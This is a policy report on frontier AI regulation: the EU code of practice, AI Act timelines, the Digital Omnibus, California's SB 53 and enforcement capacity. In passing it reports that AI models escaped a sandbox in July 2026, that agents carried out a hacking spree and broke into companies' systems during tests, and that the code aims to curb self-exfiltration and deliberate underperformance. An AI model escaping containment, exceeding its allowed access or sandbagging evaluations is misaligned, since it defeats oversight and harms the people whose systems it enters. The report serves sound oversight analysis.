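On 1 December, Newsom said that four lawmakers, whom he didn't name, had drafted bills based on the recommendations, and that he would issue an order the following week so that agencies could prepare for them. *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI* (Wolffe, 2026) points to two existing proposals: Senator Josh Becker's bill to regulate the pace of AI development, and Senator Jerry McNerney's plan for safety standards and compulsory evaluations. Newsom would like the legislature to pass the bills in a special session, which would let them take effect immediately. But new members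 take office on 7 December, so Becerra will more likely decide whether to call one.

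## The EU code of practice and the duties behind it

Two of the measures that Newsom recommended in November 2026, wider incident reporting and independent testing, already exist in some form in the European Union. They come from the AI Act and its voluntary code of practice. The Act applies even to companies that refuse to sign the code, such as Meta.

### What the Act requires

The European Commission's *Article 53* requires every provider to keep technical documentation that the authorities can request, tell companies that build products on its model what the model can and can't do, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of its training data. Providers of open-source models don't have to keep the documentation or inform those companies, unless their models pose systemic risk.

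Article 55 adds four duties for models with systemic risk: evaluation, risk mitigation, incident reporting and adequate cybersecurity. The evaluations must reflect the state of the art and include adversarial tests, in which people try to make the model misbehave. Developers must mitigate risks, including those that arise during development, and secure the hardware the model runs on as well as the model itself.

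These duties require a provider to reduce the risks, not merely describe them. But the Act doesn't specify how much mitigation is enough or what counts as adequate security, so a company relying on the Act alone would have to guess what the Commission would accept.

### What signing changes

Under both articles, a provider "may rely on" a code of practice to demonstrate compliance until the EU publishes a harmonised standard, a technical standard that European bodies write at the Commission's request. A company that follows a harmonised standard is legally presumed to comply. The code offers less protection. The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) acknowledges that following the code "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance". The Commission could therefore still find that a signatory that followed the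 code had broken the law, though this would be awkward, since it has confirmed that the code is an adequate way to comply.

The European Commission promises signatories less administrative work and more legal certainty than other companies get. Signatories have also set up a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to make sure companies apply the code consistently. The taskforce probably gives signatories some influence over how officials interpret the code.

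A company that doesn't sign has to demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess. The Act doesn't define these means. The AI Office sent its first requests for information on 24 August 2026. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, writes that the requests show the office expects companies either to have signed the code or to comply with its three chapters in another way. If so, the code is the benchmark even for companies that don't sign, and they gain little by refusing.

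The Commission's list in September 2026 had 21 full signatories, including Mistral, IBM and Cohere as well as the large American developers. Meta was still missing, as were Alibaba, DeepSeek and Tencent. xAI, which signed only the safety chapter, must show in other ways that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. The safety chapter is relevant only to the few providers whose models pose systemic risk, so it affects fewer companies than the count of 21 suggests.

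### How a provider decides that a risk is acceptable

Under the safety chapter, a provider starts by writing a framework. It chooses the content, but has to include risk tiers, the safeguards it would need at each tier, and an estimate of when its models will reach the next one. The framework must be "state-of-the-art", which the glossary defines as going beyond best practice, and it defines best practice as what providers already accept. A provider therefore can't defend a weak framework by saying its competitors' are equally weak. The provider sends the AI Office the unredacted text within five business days of approving it, and later sends every update with an explanation of the changes.

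The provider must then consider the code's four compulsory systemic risks, such as loss of control and harmful manipulation, and look for others. For each risk, it writes scenarios of how harm could come about and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be, though the estimate can be as loose as "moderate".

The provider sets its own standard for whether a risk is acceptable. For the four compulsory risks, it must define measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one that the model hasn't reached. It must "describe and justify" its method and leave a safety margin for testing mistakes and failed safeguards. Signatories "will only proceed" with developing, releasing or using a model if they find its risks acceptable. If they don't, they must add safeguards and repeat the assessment, and hold back, restrict or withdraw the model "as necessary".

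Suppose a company tests its models on 100 weapon-related tasks and chooses 90 as its limit. Its new model solves 80. Under SB 53, a company with this limit in its framework could release the model, even if the limit was hard to justify. Under the code, it would first have to add a safety margin. If its testers believe a determined attacker could get the model to solve 15 more tasks, the model counts as solving 95, and the company can't go ahead without further safeguards. It could avoid this by estimating the margin at five tasks, but it would have to explain to the AI Office why five was enough, and why a model that solves almost 90 weapon-related tasks is acceptable at all.

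The code also commits Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind (Google signed for DeepMind) to stop developing a model if they find its risks unacceptable, a promise they have weakened in their own policies. It makes no exception for a company whose competitors are advancing quickly. The commitment is only as strict as each company's judgment of what is acceptable, and a company could presumably withdraw from the voluntary code, though the regulator would know that it had.

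### Tests, outside evaluators and security

A signatory's evaluations must be at least state of the art. They must bring out as much of a model's ability as a realistic attacker could, and reduce the chance that the model deliberately underperforms. The code suggests that evaluators need at least 20 business days for most tests. The provider chooses the tests, and the AI Office sees the results. The required standard rises as researchers elsewhere develop better tests.

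Independent evaluators must also test the model. They cannot depend on the provider financially or operationally, and must reach their conclusions free from its control. The code allows a provider to skip outside evaluation in two cases. The first is when the new model is at least as safe as an earlier one that has been through the process or was on the market before July 2025. The second is when the provider searched early, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and found nobody qualified. In that second case, it must count the missing evaluation as a source of uncertainty when it decides whether the risks are acceptable, and justify the omission to the AI Office.

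After release, providers must give independent researchers free access to their most capable models, including the models' written reasoning and a version with the fewest safeguards. Providers may not retaliate against researchers who follow basic rules. A provider can normally delay publication of the findings by no more than 30 business days, so researchers can publish results that the company would prefer to keep private.

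The provider decides which attackers its security must withstand, but they have to include insiders and capable criminal groups. The code describes such a criminal group as roughly equal to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend on the attack. The code also lists specific protections, such as strong encryption, background checks and an internal register of every device that stores model weights. A provider may replace many of these with alternatives that achieve the same aim. One aim is to stop models from copying themselves out of the company, and for this the code suggests a sandbox, which is an isolated environment. OpenAI's models escaped this kind of environment in July 2026.

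The code also covers who inside a company is responsible for risk. One way to comply is to assign risk monitoring to an executive who doesn't also run research or product development, supported by internal audit. Few companies had promised anything similar. When Stelling and colleagues scored twelve frameworks, the median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was 0%, and seven companies scored 0% on internal audit. Companies seem to need help with this part of the code. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, published in October 2026, is a legal analysis with a detailed checklist for dividing these responsibilities.

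### Reports to the AI Office

The most informative document under the code is the model report, which a provider completes before putting a model on the market. It contains:

- a detailed justification for considering the risks acceptable, and the conditions under which it would no longer hold;
- all evaluation results relevant to those risks, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each test;
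- any available reports from outside evaluators and security reviewers;
- the safeguards in place and their known limitations;
- an outline of how the company plans to develop the model over the next six months.

A company must give the AI Office access to the report by the day of release, redacting only what national security law requires. If it is acting in good faith, it can send an interim version and deliver the rest up to 15 business days later. A company must also update the report for its most capable models at least every six months, unless little has changed or a better model is about to replace them.

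The company doesn't need the office's approval to release a model, so if officials found the justification unconvincing, they would usually be objecting after customers had started using the model.

The public sees much less. Signatories only have to publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks", and they can remove commercially sensitive material. A company could argue that publication isn't necessary and publish nothing.

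Serious incidents have deadlines that the code sets and the company can't change. They run from the day the company becomes aware that its model was involved:

| Event | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and theft of model weights | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
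| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or breach of fundamental rights | 15 days |

A company has to report an incident even if it only suspects, with reasonable likelihood, that its model caused it. The company then sends updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident. The reports go to the AI Office and sometimes to national authorities.

The five-day category seems to fit the attack on Hugging Face much better than anything in SB 53. But the code defers to the Act's definitions, and the Act's definition of a serious incident doesn't mention cybersecurity breaches. A company could argue that a break-in with little damage is not a serious incident, so the deadline doesn't apply. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that the Hugging Face attack was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

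OpenAI told the AI Office about that attack. But it filed no formal report on another security incident, known as RubyGems, a Commission spokesperson confirmed in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. The office knew about the incident and was in contact with the company. Euractiv notes that the law isn't entirely clear about how serious an incident must be to require a report, so OpenAI may or may not have breached it.

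### Whether practice has changed

Two days after the code appeared, AI Frontiers' guest commentary *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) predicted that it would probably make frontier companies' practices safer. The prediction is hard to check. Model reports are confidential, so outsiders can't easily tell how many companies have filed them or how good they are. In November 2026, even the Commission was asking how OpenAI and Anthropic had changed their risk assessment and security after that year's incidents, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026).

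The clearest public evidence of the code's influence is the Frontier Governance Framework that OpenAI published in May 2026 to match California's SB 53 and the code. Its four risk categories, including harmful manipulation, match the code's four compulsory ones. OpenAI very likely included manipulation because of the code, since SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk doesn't mention it.

But OpenAI's framework appears to fall short of the code on manipulation. It defines no tiers for that risk, while the code requires measurable tiers for all four risks on its compulsory list and allows other criteria only for risks outside it. The framework also ties no safeguards to its tiers for hacking, although the code asks for at least a high-level description of the safeguards needed at each tier. OpenAI may have given the AI Office a fuller version. If it didn't, it published a framework with these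 gaps almost a year after the code came out, despite having signed the code.

OpenAI's *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026) describes the company's preparations for European enforcement. Most of the safety work it lists predates the code, including the Preparedness Framework, system cards and a network of outside testers. A sceptic could fairly conclude that OpenAI was using the regulator's terms to describe what it already did. But the account may also understate how much the code required of OpenAI, because the company has an interest in appearing to have been responsible all along.

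An external evaluation in 2026 is also poor evidence that the code changed a developer's behavior, because leading developers were already using external evaluators before they signed. Researchers would need to compare practices before and after signing. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) provides a baseline by comparing the code's third draft with what leading companies already did or had promised.

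The code could require a good deal from companies that take it seriously. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve company frameworks against standards adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and the scores ranged from 8% (Cohere) to 34% (Anthropic). Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Cohere and Anthropic have both signed the code, which calls for companies to set measurable risk tiers and justify them in writing. The scores cover only what companies wrote down, so some may have better practices than their documents suggest.

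### Whether a voluntary code can constrain

Critics have good reason to doubt that the code can constrain developers, because companies choose how much risk is acceptable and the public can't see most of the evidence. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, Martino Lena (2026) argues that the office has little power over the definitions it relies on for enforcement. Companies decide what "safe" means, which test results are conclusive and when to stop testing, and Martino Lena objects that they don't have to disclose these as decisions. This is a little too strong for the code's signatories, who must record their key decisions and the reasons for their methods and hand them over if the AI Office asks, though officials have to know what to ask for. The paper proposes a public taxonomy that would make the choices visible without dictating them.

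A related weakness is that the office relies mostly on what companies report about themselves. In an open letter that Uuk describes, The Future Society and other groups argue that the most demanding duties depend on providers' self-declarations. They want the EU to be able to check claims about computing power and test results. Outside evaluators help check the test results, but the provider chooses them and usually pays them.

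Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that refuses has the same duties under the Act and faces the same maximum fine. The code's voluntary status is therefore a weaker objection, and a mass withdrawal would be less damaging than it sounds.

The complaint that companies set their own criteria applies to SB 53 as well, but the consequences are different.

| Question | EU code and AI Act | SB 53 |
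|---|---|---|
| Who writes the framework? | The developer, with compulsory risks and measurable tiers | The developer, on ten topics |
| Can an official reject it as too weak? | Yes | No |
| Must outsiders test the model? | Yes, with two exceptions | No, but the developer discloses their role |
| Who sees the full framework? | The AI Office | The public sees a version with redactions |
| What must the public see? | Summaries, where necessary | The framework and a report on each new model |
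| Highest fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation |

California's attorney general can sue a company for breaking its framework but not for writing a bad one, even one with very lax risk limits. In Europe, a company has to show in its framework that the remaining risks are acceptable. If the Commission disagrees, it can require further mitigation under the Act, whether or not the company has signed the code.

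SB 53 requires more public disclosure than the EU code. The Midas Project could accuse OpenAI of ignoring its own framework because California had made the company publish one. A watchdog in Brussels might see only summaries of the framework and the model report. Companies covered by both laws have to show the public a redacted text and a regulator the full one, and they would have trouble explaining a large difference between the two.

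The strongest power in the European system is to reject a company's idea of acceptable risk, but there is no public example of its use yet. Officials might hesitate to use it, because they would have to defend a scientific judgement about a risk that nobody can measure well against a company that knows its model better than they do. If the version of OpenAI's framework they hold also lacks tiers for manipulation, they could start by objecting to that, without settling any scientific question, because the code plainly requires those tiers.

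## Obligations that start later

AI laws can start late in several ways, some of which leave developers much freer than others. The EU AI Act's duties for model providers began on 2 August 2025, but the European Commission had no power to reject a company's view of acceptable risk until a year later. Sceptics often complain that AI laws start late, and they complained more in 2026, when the EU postponed a large part of the Act.

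| Kind of delay | What it means for a company | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Start date in the original law | It has no duty yet, but knows when the duty will begin | New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 |
| Grace period before penalties | It has a duty, but no authority will fine it | EU model duties from August 2025 to August 2026 |
| Exemption for products already on the market | It can keep selling older products under the old rules | EU models released before August 2025 |
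| Postponement voted later | It has no duty for longer than the original law planned | EU rules on high-risk systems |

The main harm of a postponement is to the law's credibility, because companies learn that other deadlines might be postponed too. It also penalises companies that spent money preparing for the original date.

### The European timetable for models

The EU AI Act's chapter on general-purpose models has applied since 2 August 2025, but artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 113* shows that the article on fines for providers of these models did not apply until 2 August 2026, the Act's general start date. The AI Office's powers to investigate began on the same day. In the year between, according to Wilson Sonsini, the office supported companies, received information from them and held technical dialogues about compliance. Agence Europe's *AI Act obligations officially enter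 into force in EU* said that signatories of the code of practice should get time to implement it.

The third date is 2 August 2027, when models released before 2 August 2025 must comply. Developers therefore had two years to bring a model released in the EU on 1 August 2025 into compliance, but a model released a day later had to comply immediately. This difference has limited practical effect because leading developers replace their best models within months. By August 2027, few customers are likely to be using a frontier model from early 2025, although some people may still be running older models they downloaded.

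A developer could try to claim the exemption for a new release by treating it as an update to an older model. Wilson Sonsini advises providers to determine which of their models qualify for the extra time and to document their reasoning, which suggests that the answer is not always obvious.

### OpenAI's releases in the year without fines

OpenAI released several models between August 2025 and August 2026. If each counts as a new model under the Act, OpenAI had to meet its EU duties for all of them, although the AI Office could not fine it at the time for failing to do so.

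| Model | Release | Time until the AI Office could impose fines |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | Almost a year |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | Almost nine months |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | Almost eight months |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 5 February 2026 | Almost six months |
| GPT-5.6 | Preview in June 2026, full release in July | Two months at most |

If OpenAI had released GPT-5.1 without the evaluations that the Act requires, the AI Office could have raised the matter in a technical dialogue, but it could not have ordered OpenAI to hand over documents. OpenAI faced no risk of a fine, so only other consequences, such as a damaged reputation or a bad start with its future regulator, could have deterred it.

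OpenAI would still have had a reason to fix the problem before August 2026. The duties continue while a model is on the market, so the office could have acted on any breach still going on when its powers began. But it would probably have struggled to fine OpenAI for a breach that had already ended. A developer could therefore have skipped the evaluations, sold the model for eight months and withdrawn it in July 2026 with little legal risk. There is no public evidence that any company did this.

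The attack on Hugging Face became public 17 days before the AI Office could have fined anyone for failing to report it. OpenAI told the office anyway, which suggests that a duty can have some influence before it is enforceable. But the attack was already public, and OpenAI may have seen little point in staying quiet.

GPT-6 Astra, released in September, came out under the full regime, so the gap in enforcement is now over for new models.

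### What the Digital Omnibus postponed

The EU postponed parts of the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation the Commission proposed in November 2025. Parliament approved it on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. It took effect on 27 July, six days before the earliest deadline it moved.

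The Omnibus mainly delays the rules for high-risk AI systems, which are systems that people use for sensitive purposes or that form part of regulated products. Cooley compares the old and new dates:

| Systems | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems for uses such as hiring, education, credit and law enforcement | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Safety components in regulated products such as medical devices and toys | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

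The recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) give the official reasons for the delay. A company that sells a high-risk system has to show that the system meets requirements on matters such as data quality and human oversight. The easiest way is to follow harmonised standards, but the European standards bodies had not finished writing them. Some systems also need approval from an independent assessment body, and member states were late in setting up the authorities and procedures needed for such approvals. Under the original date, companies would have had to prove compliance without finished standards, and some would have needed a certificate that very few bodies could issue.

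Industry had been asking for more time on these grounds, as the lawyer Nils Rauer of Pinsent Masons pointed out. Objections came mostly from civil society. In July 2025, before the proposal, 52 organisations, academics and other experts signed EDRi's *Open Joint Letter against the Delaying and Reopening of the AI Act* (2025), which opposed any mechanism to "stop the clock". In November, 127 groups called the wider package of digital reforms an attempt to "covertly dismantle" Europe's protections, in a letter published in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The EU must uphold hard-won protections for digital human rights* (2025). Amnesty International's letter *Safeguard the AI Act* asked EU institutions to reject the AI Omnibus altogether, partly because it would weaken safeguards for medical AI.

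The critics won some changes. Lawmakers rejected the Commission's proposal to let companies skip the public register if they decided that their systems were not high-risk after all. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Omnibus* still objects that these companies will have to publish less information, which makes it harder for outsiders to check whether they classified their systems correctly.

These complaints about hiring software, medical devices and machinery are serious, but they have little to do with whether OpenAI or Anthropic must assess the risk that a model helps someone build a weapon. The Omnibus did not change the dates for model providers' duties or for the AI Office's power to enforce them. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) warns against seeing the Omnibus as a broad pause. The EU delayed much of its AI Act, but it did not delay most of the obligations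 on frontier developers.

### Postponed rules that still affect frontier developers

A few of the delayed rules do apply to frontier developers. The one that affects them most directly requires providers to mark synthetic text, images, audio and video so that software can detect them. The Omnibus delayed this duty by four months, to 2 December 2026, for systems already on the market before 2 August, including the big chatbots and image generators. Newer systems had to comply from August, and the delay for older ones has now ended.

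A frontier developer that sold a high-risk system itself, such as an OpenAI tool for screening job applicants, would also have to follow the high-risk rules from December 2027, like any other provider. Probably more often, another company would build such a tool on OpenAI's model. The two companies would then have to agree in writing on the information and technical access that OpenAI provides so that the other company can comply. The same requirement applies to suppliers of models for medical devices from August 2028.

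When a customer turns an existing AI system into a high-risk one, the original provider must normally share documentation and known limitations and give access for testing, unless it clearly prohibited customers from using the system in that way. A line in a developer's terms of service may therefore be enough to avoid this duty, at least where the developer isn't knowingly supplying a high-risk product.

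The high-risk rules also exempt many older systems. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that a system on the market before the new date falls under the rules only if someone substantially modifies it afterwards. The European Union applies the exemption to every unit of the same type and model, so a company that sells one unit before the date can keep selling others as long as the design stays the same. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. Most AI products change often, which should limit the exemption's effect, but it still gives companies a reason to launch early and then avoid major improvements.

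The Omnibus made the law stricter for frontier developers in one area. After a scandal involving Grok, xAI's chatbot, lawmakers banned AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers general systems as well as specialised ones. A provider breaks it if its system can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such material without much technical effort, and the provider has not put reasonable and adequate safeguards in place.

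This is a substantive duty, because a company cannot satisfy it by publishing and following its own policy. It has applied since 2 December 2026, less than seven months after negotiators agreed on the text, and Cooley notes that systems already on the market are not exempt. The EU can evidently impose a rule on AI developers quickly when lawmakers agree on the harm. It may have helped that everyone can recognise this harm when it happens, which is not true of a model's contribution to a future catastrophe.

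### New York, Illinois and South Korea

California gave developers only three months between the signing of SB 53 and the start of its main duties. New York's RAISE Act starts on 1 January 2027, a year after Governor Hochul first signed it. Since the largest developers already have to publish frameworks under California's nearly identical law, the public has lost fairly little from the wait. The delay mainly affects requirements that California's law lacks, such as the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and the registration of large developers.

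The delay in Illinois is more significant. Its law takes effect in January 2027, but the yearly outside audits do not begin until 2028, about 18 months after Governor Pritzker signed it. California has no audit duty to cover the interim. As of December 2026, the Illinois audit duty is still 13 months away. OpenAI took about that long to get from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, so the first auditors may be examining models a generation newer than those that led legislators to act.

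South Korea has gone furthest in separating the start of duties from the start of penalties. Its AI Basic Act, which supports industry and sets rules on safety and transparency, took effect on 22 January 2026. Developers of the most advanced systems may have to identify, assess and reduce risks if their models meet criteria that include training with more than 10^26 operations. But *South Korea becomes second after EU to fully implement comprehensive AI law* (Yoo, 2026) reported that the government promised to hold off on investigations and fines for at least a year. The International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act* mentions an exception for serious social harm, such as loss of life or violations of human rights.

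The minimum one-year grace period for fines ends in January 2027. Some earlier accounts give a longer period. *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite* (Min) describes a "multi-year" grace period, but it was written in response to a draft decree, before the government had settled on a length. Fines may not begin in January 2027, because the Korea Enterprises Federation, an employers' group, asked in December for an extension, according to *경총 “AI 기본법 제재 유예 더 늘려야”…중소·스타트업도 “준비 안 됐다”* (김, 2026). The federation argues that the government still has not settled some of the detailed criteria.

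The end of the grace period may not matter much to a frontier developer, because the maximum fine is 30 million won (roughly $20,000). A company with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in that much in about 13 seconds. Min's broader criticism, that the government designed the law to have little effect, holds up better than the estimate of how long the grace period would last.

### Whether the delays are justified

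The best argument for phasing in a law is that people cannot comply with requirements nobody has explained. One AI developer told the Korean federation that a company might build its systems to fit provisional criteria and then have to rebuild them when the rules changed. Small companies find this especially hard. In a survey presented at South Korea's National Assembly in January, only 2% of 101 startups said they had a plan and were preparing for the law. Regulators also need time to hire experts and learn how the technology works, and a court defeat over a badly reasoned first fine could weaken later enforcement.

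Much of this applies to Europe's high-risk rules, which cover thousands of possible products and many small firms. It applies less well to frontier developers, which are few and rich, and most of which already had safety frameworks. They also had more guidance than sellers of high-risk systems, because the code of practice was ready when their duties began. The code had been published only weeks earlier, so a few months without fines would have been reasonable. A full year is harder to defend, given that OpenAI released at least five models in that time.

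Critics of postponement also worry that if missing standards are enough to delay a rule, companies that would prefer no rule have little reason to help finish the standards. The Omnibus partly addresses this by setting fixed dates that apply whether or not the standards are ready. The European Union also tells the Commission to have the supporting measures in place in time to "avoid further delays". But the original dates were fixed too, and lawmakers postponed them less than a week before they were due to take effect.

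A grace period is easier to justify if officials use it to find out what companies are doing. The AI Office spent its year talking to providers and was ready to send formal requests within weeks of gaining its powers. South Korea suspended most investigations as well as fines, so its officials will have learned less about compliance when they have to decide whether to extend the period. A better design for frontier developers would let regulators demand documents and test models from the first day, and delay only the fines.

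## Who enforces the laws and with what means

To penalise a company for breaking a law, officials have to notice the breach, obtain evidence, understand the evidence well enough to judge it, and impose a remedy. If they fail at any step, the company pays no penalty, so the chance of a penalty is the product of the chances of success at each step. Officials who succeed half the time at each step will penalise one breach in sixteen, or about 6%. The developer with $50 billion in revenue, which stood to gain $208 million from a breach, would need to face a 14% chance of the maximum EU fine before complying made financial sense. That would require officials to succeed about 61% of the time at every step.

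### How California finds out about breaches

Cal OES receives incident reports and risk summaries through a confidential portal, which does little to help it detect breaches of the law. If a company conceals an incident, Cal OES receives no report, just as if no incident had happened. SB 53 provides no auditors who could tell the difference and gives the agency no power to demand documents.

ARI (Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group) predicted that the attorney general would rely on "media reports, whistleblower tips, and suspicions", and that enforcement would probably reach only fairly egregious cases. ARI was arguing against SB 53 as a model for federal law, so it had a reason to stress the gaps, but events in 2026 have gone much as it predicted. The Midas Project made both public complaints about OpenAI's framework using publicly available documents. Hugging Face noticed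 the July attack, and Reuters linked OpenAI to the hijacked German website. There is no public sign that a Californian official discovered any of these cases first.

Bauer-Kahan told the August hearing that it was "unclear" whether anyone was complying with SB 53, which is true of some duties but not others. OpenAI and Anthropic have published frameworks, and Cal OES knows which companies have sent summaries of their internal risks. A large developer on the default three-month schedule would have sent three by the end of September. Cal OES could probably publish a list of companies and filing dates without revealing what the summaries contain. But the list wouldn't show whether a summary was accurate or whether a company was following its framework, so compliance on those points would still be unclear.

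### SB 53's whistleblower rules

Employees are the most likely to know that a company has ignored its own framework. SB 53 protects those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents when they report concerns to the attorney general, a federal authority or a colleague with the power to investigate. They need reasonable cause to believe that the company has violated the act, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public because of a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, update the employee who made the report every month on the investigation, and share the reports with directors every quarter.

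SB 53's whistleblower protections cover only risk staff, which is a bigger problem for some breaches than for others. If a company skips an evaluation that its framework requires, the people who run evaluations will know, and the act protects them. But a security engineer or a contractor may be the first to notice an incident. Whether the act protects the engineer depends on the job description, and it does not protect the contractor. California's general labour law protects employees who report suspected violations of any statute, which helps the engineer but may not help the contractor.

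An employee who suffers retaliation can sue, but only for injunctions and attorneys' fees, according to Regulatory Oversight's *California Charts the Frontier With First Law Setting Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (2025). A court could order the company to stop retaliating. The employee would have to rely on other laws to recover lost pay or unvested shares. At a company whose value is rising quickly, those shares may be worth more than several years' salary, so a cautious employee has a strong reason to stay quiet.

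Nobody outside the state government knows how many employees have submitted tips. From January 2027, the attorney general must publish an anonymised annual report on these tips.

### What the attorney general can do with a tip

California Attorney General Rob Bonta can investigate under his general powers, which include subpoenas. His experience with OpenAI suggests that getting evidence is hard even when an incident is publicly known. In the lawsuit he announced on 16 November, the state alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", some blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen communications with outsiders, and that it withheld details of all the incidents it knew about (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). If these allegations are accurate, the attorney general could not get a full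 list of incidents from OpenAI without going to court.

The state is also short of people who can judge technical evidence. *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*, by the lawyers Hirst and Hossain, reported after the 2025 legislative session that Bonta had announced plans to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists". The state can pay outside experts in a particular case. But to decide whether OpenAI's model had long-range autonomy in February, for example, an official would have needed to understand the company's proxy tests and what they left out.

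Eleven months after SB 53's main duties began, no case seeking a penalty under the law is publicly known. The lawsuit against OpenAI does not appear to be one. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) describes claims about deceptive safety statements and a public nuisance, and Johnson's account of the complaint mentions no SB 53 claim. An SB 53 claim about the Hugging Face attack would have started at a disadvantage, since Cal OES had already told lawmakers that OpenAI didn't have to report the attack.

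### The AI Office's powers

The European Commission has more ways to learn about a breach, and it uses most of them through the AI Office. Companies that signed the code of practice send the office their full frameworks and model reports. The office has also opened a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a channel for companies that build products on other companies' models, according to Mätzler. A Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts, appointed by the Commission in June 2026, can formally alert the Commission to a systemic risk.

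If officials suspect a problem, they can use increasingly intrusive powers:

1. They can talk to the company informally. Wilson Sonsini notes that these "technical compliance dialogues" may intensify now that the office has formal powers behind it.
2. They can demand documents. The request must state its legal basis, its purpose and a deadline, as the European Commission's *Article 91* sets out.
3. They can evaluate the model themselves or appoint independent experts to do it, with access to the source code. They may do this when documents are not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the panel.
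4. They can require the company to comply, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* explains that if a company didn't answer a request for documents, the Commission would send a second request, and could fine the company if it ignored that one too. The office can therefore put far more pressure on a company that withholds documents than California can under SB 53.

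The Digital Omnibus gave the AI Office new powers over AI systems, which are products such as chatbots rather than the models inside them. Since 27 July 2026, the AI Office has been the only supervisor of most systems, such as ChatGPT, that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. It also supervises AI systems in very large online platforms and search engines. CADE Project's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* lists the exceptions, which include AI in regulated products such as medical devices, certain other high-risk systems, and systems for law enforcement, border management, banks and courts.

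For the systems it supervises, the office can now inspect a company's premises, accept binding commitments and impose periodic penalties that grow for as long as a breach continues. According to Mondaq, these penalties can reach 5% of average daily turnover, or about $7 million a day for the developer with $50 billion in revenue. Inspections could be especially useful, because officials would no longer depend entirely on what a company chose to send. But the office received these powers as a supervisor of products, so a company might challenge an inspection that concerned only a model it had not released.

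### The AI Office's staff

The AI Office had more than 140 staff in June 2026, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit. Most of the unit's staff had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, gave these figures in a reply to a member of the European Parliament, which Pisonero Hernández reported in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*.

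Pour Demain, a think tank that campaigns for full enforcement of the Act, has recommended at least 160 staff by 2030. According to Lawfare, this covers only the supervision of general-purpose models, while much of the office works on other things, such as promoting AI in industry. The recommendation is therefore better compared with the safety unit, which would have to become about four times as large, than with the office's total of 140. The gap may be somewhat smaller than this suggests, because lawyers and policy staff in other units also work on model supervision.

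A staff of 40 has to read the model reports, updated frameworks and incident reports of every provider whose models pose systemic risk. If there were ten such providers, there would be four people for each, and a single contested evaluation could occupy more than four people for months. The Omnibus added chatbots and platforms to the office's work, which probably leaves less time for supervising each provider. Still, no American state has close to this capacity for supervising frontier developers.

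### What the AI Office has done since August

Virkkunen told Euractiv that the office sent its first formal requests in August. It asked some developers of the most advanced models how they protect their models from theft by people or AI, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor the use of a model after release. Virkkunen didn't name the companies, but she said the office had left out some developers because it had already been in close dialogue with them.

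Borak (2026) reports in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received requests in that round. Euractiv adds that the requests to this larger group concerned copyright. They went to developers that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered earlier informal questions.

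On 31 July, Commission officials said that OpenAI and Anthropic had both informed them of the hacking incidents before these became public, according to Foo (2026). In Anthropic's case, Claude models had broken into three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. Both developers then voluntarily handed over documents. The AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), which relies on Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The Euronews article called the matter an investigation.

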